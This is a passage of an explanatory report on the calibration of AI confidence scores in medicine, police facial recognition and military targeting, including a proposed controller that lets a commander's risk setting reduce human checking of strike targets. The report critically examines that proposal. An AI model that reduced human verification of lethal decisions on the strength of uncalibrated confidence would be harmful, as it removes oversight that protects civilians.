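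These large shifts are in token probabilities. Stated confidence appears to be more stable, at least under small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two slightly different ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was very stable when the request for an answer was reworded (0.986 on its robustness measure) and somewhat less stable when the request for confidence was reworded (0.913). Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble.

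However, a high correlation does not show that calibration stayed the same. If one wording produces confidences of 60%, 70% and 80% for three groups of answers and another produces 75%, 85% and 95%, the correlation is perfect. But if the answers are equally accurate under both wordings, at most one set of confidences can be calibrated.

Some tendencies persist when the request for confidence is reworded. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and for four of them the error changed by less than 10 percentage points. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It identified internal components of the small model Qwen2.5-3B that raise its stated confidence, and six to eight of the ten most important were the same under three other wordings.

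A minor change to the prompt can also make the stated confidence unreadable to software. With one paraphrase of the question, the researchers' software could extract a confidence number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's responses on one set of questions. When the researchers asked models to explain their reasoning, the software took the first character of the response as the answer, so Llama-3.2-3B's measured accuracy on a science test fell from 75% to 10%. Accuracy was 71% when they took the answer from the end of the same text. A hospital that tests a new prompt therefore has to check its grading software before it blames the model for a poor result.

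Even the order of the options matters. Zhang and colleagues shuffled MedJev's candidate answers three times. On the questions about biomedical figures, accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but about one answer in ten changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Average accuracy can therefore look stable even when the answer for a particular case depends on the order of the options.

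### Clinicians' own answers

A clinician may enter a diagnosis and ask the model how likely that diagnosis is to be right, which is a different task from rating the model's own answer. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers and plausible wrong ones without saying where the answers came from. The models' stated confidence was on average only 5.6 percentage points higher for the correct answer. It was lower for the correct answer in 22% of the pairs and the same for both answers in 46%.

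Wording mattered more than that. Giving a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised stated confidence by 11.4 points. If the same happens with medical terms, a model could state noticeably different confidence in "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack". The experiment used general knowledge questions and small open models, so the size of this effect in clinical software is unknown. Testing the model's confidence in its own diagnoses would not reveal the effect.

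### Sampling settings and model updates

Agreement across repeated answers depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that determines how often the model chooses less likely tokens. The effect can be calculated if, for example, the model chooses between two diagnoses with a single token and, at a temperature of 1, picks pneumonia 70% of the time and heart failure 30%.

| Temperature | Expected agreement on pneumonia |
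|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0 | 100% |

Pneumonia remains the most common answer at every temperature. If that answer is correct for 70% of such patients, agreement is calibrated at a temperature of 1 and 30 percentage points too high at 0. An operator who lowers the temperature to get more consistent reports would also make the displayed confidence more extreme.

This calculation does not show how the temperature affects a percentage that the model writes. Kim and Kang always used the most likely token, so their results do not show this either. They also kept each model's default system prompt. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a vendor or hospital puts before every conversation. Because it precedes the answer, it could plausibly shift token probabilities too, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

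Other added instructions can change which questions a model answers. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework meant to make medical models more cautious. BODHI raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Confidence figures collected without BODHI would be of little use for judging the same models with it, because they would now often ask for more information before giving a diagnosis. Maximin Lange, one of the framework's developers, says it has been tested only on written cases.

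A vendor's update can raise or lower a model's confidence. The Decoder reports that Muse Spark 1.1 makes far fewer false statements because it declines to answer more often, while Grok 4.5 makes more than its predecessor despite its broader knowledge. These reports do not compare calibration on the same medical cases before and after an update, but they are a good reason not to assume that a more capable version has more reliable confidence.

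### What one configuration says about another

A test of one configuration can reveal a general tendency, such as overconfidence on hard questions, that a similar configuration will probably share. But it cannot establish that answers given with 80% confidence under a new prompt will be right 80% of the time, or that a threshold chosen for the old prompt will select equally reliable answers under the new one. There is direct evidence that such transfers fail for token probabilities. Whether they also fail for stated confidence remains an open question, because the published checks mostly examine correlations under mild rewording.

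Kim and Kang recommend testing confidence under the prompt users will have. The tester should also record the exact model version, the system prompt, the temperature, the request for confidence and the rule for grading answers. In the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, for example, updating any of the three models behind the traffic lights could have changed the colours.

After an update, a hospital can repeat the test on stored cases, as it can with other software. If the answers are the same but average stated confidence rises from 75% to 85%, the hospital knows without grading any answers that the average error has moved by ten points. If the answers have changed, the hospital has to grade them again. With 400 cases and an accuracy of 75%, the accuracy estimate is precise to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to notice a large shift but not to check every disease separately.

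## Do the tests carry over to policing and military systems?

Only in part. A police force or an army can test recognition software much as a hospital tests a risk model, provided it uses images whose subjects it already knows. Testing the same software in daily use is much harder, because a clinical calibration test needs four things:

- outcomes that somebody eventually learns, both for the cases the software flagged and for those it did not
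- many similar cases, often hundreds with the event and hundreds without
- a population that stays much the same between the test and later use
- a fixed output, from the same software version with the same settings

Hospitals often lack one of these, for example when only flagged patients have the definitive test. Police forces and armies can lack all four.

### What a face-match score means

British police use facial recognition to identify people in CCTV stills, phone footage and similar images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos, about 25,000 times a month. The software gives each custody photo a similarity score and lists the photos that score above a threshold. As with tuberculosis software, the score is specific to the product.

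A facial recognition score measures how alike two images are. The probability that a match is correct also depends on how likely the person was to be in the database, which neither image shows. Even Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes much police use of the technology, calls it a "probability score".

A 2018 dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software shows the difference. The American Civil Liberties Union used the software to compare photos of members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. At the default confidence threshold of 80%, it returned 28 matches, all false because the arrest photos showed other people. If 80% had been the probability of a correct match, no more than about 6 of the 28 should have been wrong. Amazon replied that it recommended a threshold of 99% for police work. That would have produced fewer matches, but any that remained would still have been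 false.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the British police software. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 photos, 3,513 times with the volunteer's own photo included and 3,914 times without it. The laboratory therefore knew the right answer to every search. The last two columns of the table also depend on an assumption about how many of the people police search for are in the database.

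| Searches and threshold | Correct person listed, if in the database | False result, if not | Results that include the correct person, if half are in the database | The same, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 97% | 80% |
| All, 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 75% | 25% |
| White women, 0.80 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Black women, 0.80 | 99.4% | 9.9% | 91% | 53% |

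If one in ten of the people police search for is in the database, a result at the 0.80 threshold is almost certain to include the right person when they search for a white woman, but only slightly more likely than not when they search for a Black woman. A result can also list several people, which lowers the probability that any one of them is the right person.

A police force could turn scores into probabilities, but it would need separate corrections for different groups and an estimate of how often the person being searched for is in the database. That estimate would be different for burglary suspects, many of whom have been arrested before, than for missing people.

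### From the laboratory to police searches

The laboratory's photos were in focus and showed the whole face, although the lighting was mostly uncontrolled. Its database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database gives more chances for a false match. At a threshold of 0.85, only 0.2% of the laboratory's searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match. If every additional photo carried the same small risk, roughly one in five such searches would produce a false match in a database of 19 million photos. This estimate is crude because the real database has a different mix of people, but it suggests that a threshold that looks safe in the laboratory may not be safe in use.

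The same effect appears in live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Computer Weekly reports a false-match rate of one in 6,000 for one system with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 images. A list ten times as long would produce about ten times as many false matches at the same threshold.

The rate of false results also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches for absent people would give a false result if the searches were spread evenly across six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. With the same software and threshold, the figure would be 13% if the searches matched the make-up of people arrested.

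### A threshold raised and lowered again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month. *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a Biometric Update article on a 2026 police inspectorate report, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

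The police gave operational reasons. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. DESIblitz reports that Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, said the council made the decision to best protect the public. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must both check every match visually, and that police must look for other evidence before acting.

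At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed potential matches from about 10,500 searches. To judge whether that was too many, the police needed to know how many of those matches were correct. The lower threshold produced three false leads for each correct one if one in four of those matches was correct, and 99 if only one in 100 was. The tuberculosis programme in Manila counted cases just above its threshold for this purpose. Wilding and Boffey report no such count by the police.

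The laboratory results cannot establish how many of the matches lost in police searches were correct. In the test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches, whereas the number of police searches with a potential match fell by three quarters. Most of the lost police matches may have been false, or real CCTV images may score much lower than the laboratory's photos, so that many correct matches were lost too. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

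Some differences between groups remain even at a higher threshold. At 0.90, the test produced no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

The threshold now in use is secret. The Home Office says the police setting finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. Of the five thresholds in the laboratory's main table, only those at 0.80 or below reach 99%, and their false-result rates range from 2.7% to 32.6%. The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not have checked the choice at the time because it learned of the bias only about a year later, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

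Choosing a threshold also raises a question of fairness that is less acute in medicine. A patient who accepts the risk of needless treatment may benefit from a correct diagnosis, whereas someone falsely matched to a suspect is harmed by a search that helps other people. A threshold can therefore have a positive net benefit for the public and still be unfair to a particular group.

### Outcomes that police rarely record

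Police usually learn more about the matches they pursue than about those they miss. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct. This figure does not include people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. A force could estimate how many it misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

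In searches of custody photos, even the outcomes of flagged cases are uncertain. An officer who rejects a candidate after comparing the two photos has not independently confirmed the person's identity, and the investigation may end without anyone doing so. Biometric Update reports that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the technology. Inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Police forces had reported no such arrests by November 2025, but weak records make that less reassuring.

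Audits might have supplied some of the missing outcomes, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 forces sent either no audit return or an incomplete one. Inspectors also found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate's announcement, adds that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match.

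The output will also change soon, because the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. Police will need a new threshold, and any probabilities calculated for the old scores will no longer apply.

### Recognising military targets

Software that identifies vehicles in satellite images is the military case closest to a clinical test. Each image either contains a tank or does not, and an analyst or another sensor can often check. There may be thousands of such cases in a large war but few in a counter-insurgency.

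The population a military system is used on is less stable than in medicine because the enemy tries to change it, for example by hiding vehicles and building decoys. A model trained on exposed vehicles in summer may also fail on partly hidden ones in winter, an example given in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff.

Military commanders already choose cut-offs for the confidence they accept from AI systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that the Israeli military's controversial use of Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants, reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted.

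### A controller with a risk knob

Lowrance and colleagues, who worked at the US Army War College, want to vary how much human checking each target receives. Analysts who recheck every detection may fall behind when software finds thousands of possible targets within minutes. The proposed controller works as follows:

1. The recognition software gives a detection a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The commander sets a knob for risk tolerance, also from 0 to 100.
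3. The controller translates each number into "low", "moderate" and "high", with overlaps. A tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high.
4. Nine rules link the two inputs to an amount of human involvement. Low confidence with low tolerance calls for the maximum, and high confidence with high tolerance for the minimum.
5. The controller averages the rules that apply, counting minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

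With maximum involvement, a person verifies every step. With minimum involvement, software finds the target, selects the weapon and checks for danger to civilians and friendly forces without human verification, but a person still makes the final decision to fire. Moderate involvement works like the minimum, except that a person also steps in when the recognition confidence or the risk assessment fails a strict threshold.

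In the example, four rules apply with equal weight. Moderate confidence with moderate tolerance requires moderate involvement. Suppose that high confidence with low tolerance also requires moderate involvement, high confidence with moderate tolerance requires the minimum, and moderate confidence with low tolerance requires the maximum. The average is then 0.5, so the target gets moderate involvement. If the commander raises the tolerance setting from 33 to 66, and moderate confidence with high tolerance also requires the minimum, the average falls to 0.125 and the same detection passes with minimum involvement.

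Turning the knob moves the decision threshold, so in principle calibrated confidence would remain useful at every setting. Because the rules are fixed, testers could calculate which detections would escape checking at each setting, and how many of them would be wrong. But nobody can tell from a tolerance of 66 how many false targets a commander would accept for each real one. The commander might also turn the knob up because analysts are overloaded, even though a mistaken strike would do just as much harm.

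The proposal for the controller treats the confidence as a probability but includes no calibration test. If only 40% of the detections with a confidence of 66 were real targets, the controller would handle them as if 66% were.

Using the controller would also make later tests harder. Analysts would inspect fewer high-confidence detections, especially when the commander accepted more risk, so they would record fewer of the errors among them. Lowrance and colleagues note that analysts must spot-check images without the software's prompts to find targets it missed. Inspecting a random sample of high-confidence detections would likewise reveal errors that would otherwise go unrecorded. Nobody has yet reported a trial of the controller, and its designers list experiments as future work.

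### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 civilians responded to targeting advice. The civilians came from nine countries, were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

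The "confidence" in this experiment was a sentence that described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

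The last row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. According to the paper, the row covers rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would receive AI advice about 524 times, close to the 516 rounds in the table, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, cadets who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it would count as rejecting correct advice.

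Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as fully tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser makes sense where testing predicts accuracy, but in this experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The cadets responded to an uninformative label, as did the lay participants who followed confident advice on logic puzzles. Nobody in the experiment saw a numerical confidence, so it cannot show whether calibrated numbers improve targeting decisions.

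### Plans and forecasts

Pfaff (2026), one of the controller's designers, has since argued in *From Reliability to Fit* that calibration has limited value for much of what armies want from AI. He accepts calibration and validation as grounds for trusting software that classifies vehicles or describes current conditions. He thinks they help least when the output is a plan, a prediction or an assessment of enemy intent, because the best available plan may still fail and one based on a coincidence in the data may succeed.

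He would instead have commanders and staff repeatedly assess how well people and software work together in their surroundings. They would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly, offers plausible explanations and improves with feedback.

The argument is convincing for plans. An army carries out one plan and never sees what the others would have achieved, just as a hospital never sees how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Hospitals can randomise some patients to estimate a treatment's effect, but a commander can hardly randomise battles.

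It is less convincing for predictions. A patient's risk of dying within 30 days also concerns the future, and testers can check it because the event is clearly defined and many patients receive similar figures. "A 70% chance that the enemy crosses the river within two days" is just as clearly defined, but there are fewer such forecasts to check. If 21 of 30 came true, the 95% interval for the true frequency would run from about 52% to 83%. The army's response to a forecast may also change what the enemy does. "The enemy intends to negotiate" is even harder to test, because nobody may ever find out whether it was true.

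Pfaff's alternative has no pass mark, so two staffs could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. His distinction between classifications and forecasts also applies to the controller he helped design. Recognising a tank is a classification and estimating whether a strike will harm civilians is a forecast, but the controller might let both pass without a human check.

### Confidence with its conditions attached

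In the opinion article *Military AI*, Oktenli proposes that a system should never show an operator a confidence percentage on its own. A confidence of 87%, for example, would appear with the range of situations in which testers had validated it, and the display would state whether the current case falls inside that range. Outside the range, or when calibrated confidence was too low for the stakes, the system would automatically lose some of its authority to act and a person would take over. Oktenli argues that this is more practical than telling operators to trust a machine the right amount, because buyers could write it into contracts and auditors could verify it.

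The proposal would correct a fault in current displays, but someone still has to define the range. Two seasons, three types of terrain, two sensors and vehicles that are either hidden or exposed make 24 combinations. If each combination needs 200 images with a target and 200 without, testers would need 9,600 images for one type of vehicle.

The system must also recognise when a case falls outside the validated range. Snow is easy to detect, but a good decoy looks like a normal target. The check for unfamiliar cases would have its own errors and threshold, and both would need testing. Handing unfamiliar cases to people would give analysts the most work when conditions change suddenly, which is when they have the least time. There may be no validated range to show for a plan.

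The National Physical Laboratory's test used clear photos and a database of 180,000. If that test set the validated range, a British police search comparing a blurred CCTV image with 19 million photos would fall outside it. Officers would see the same out-of-range warning on most searches and might soon stop reading it.
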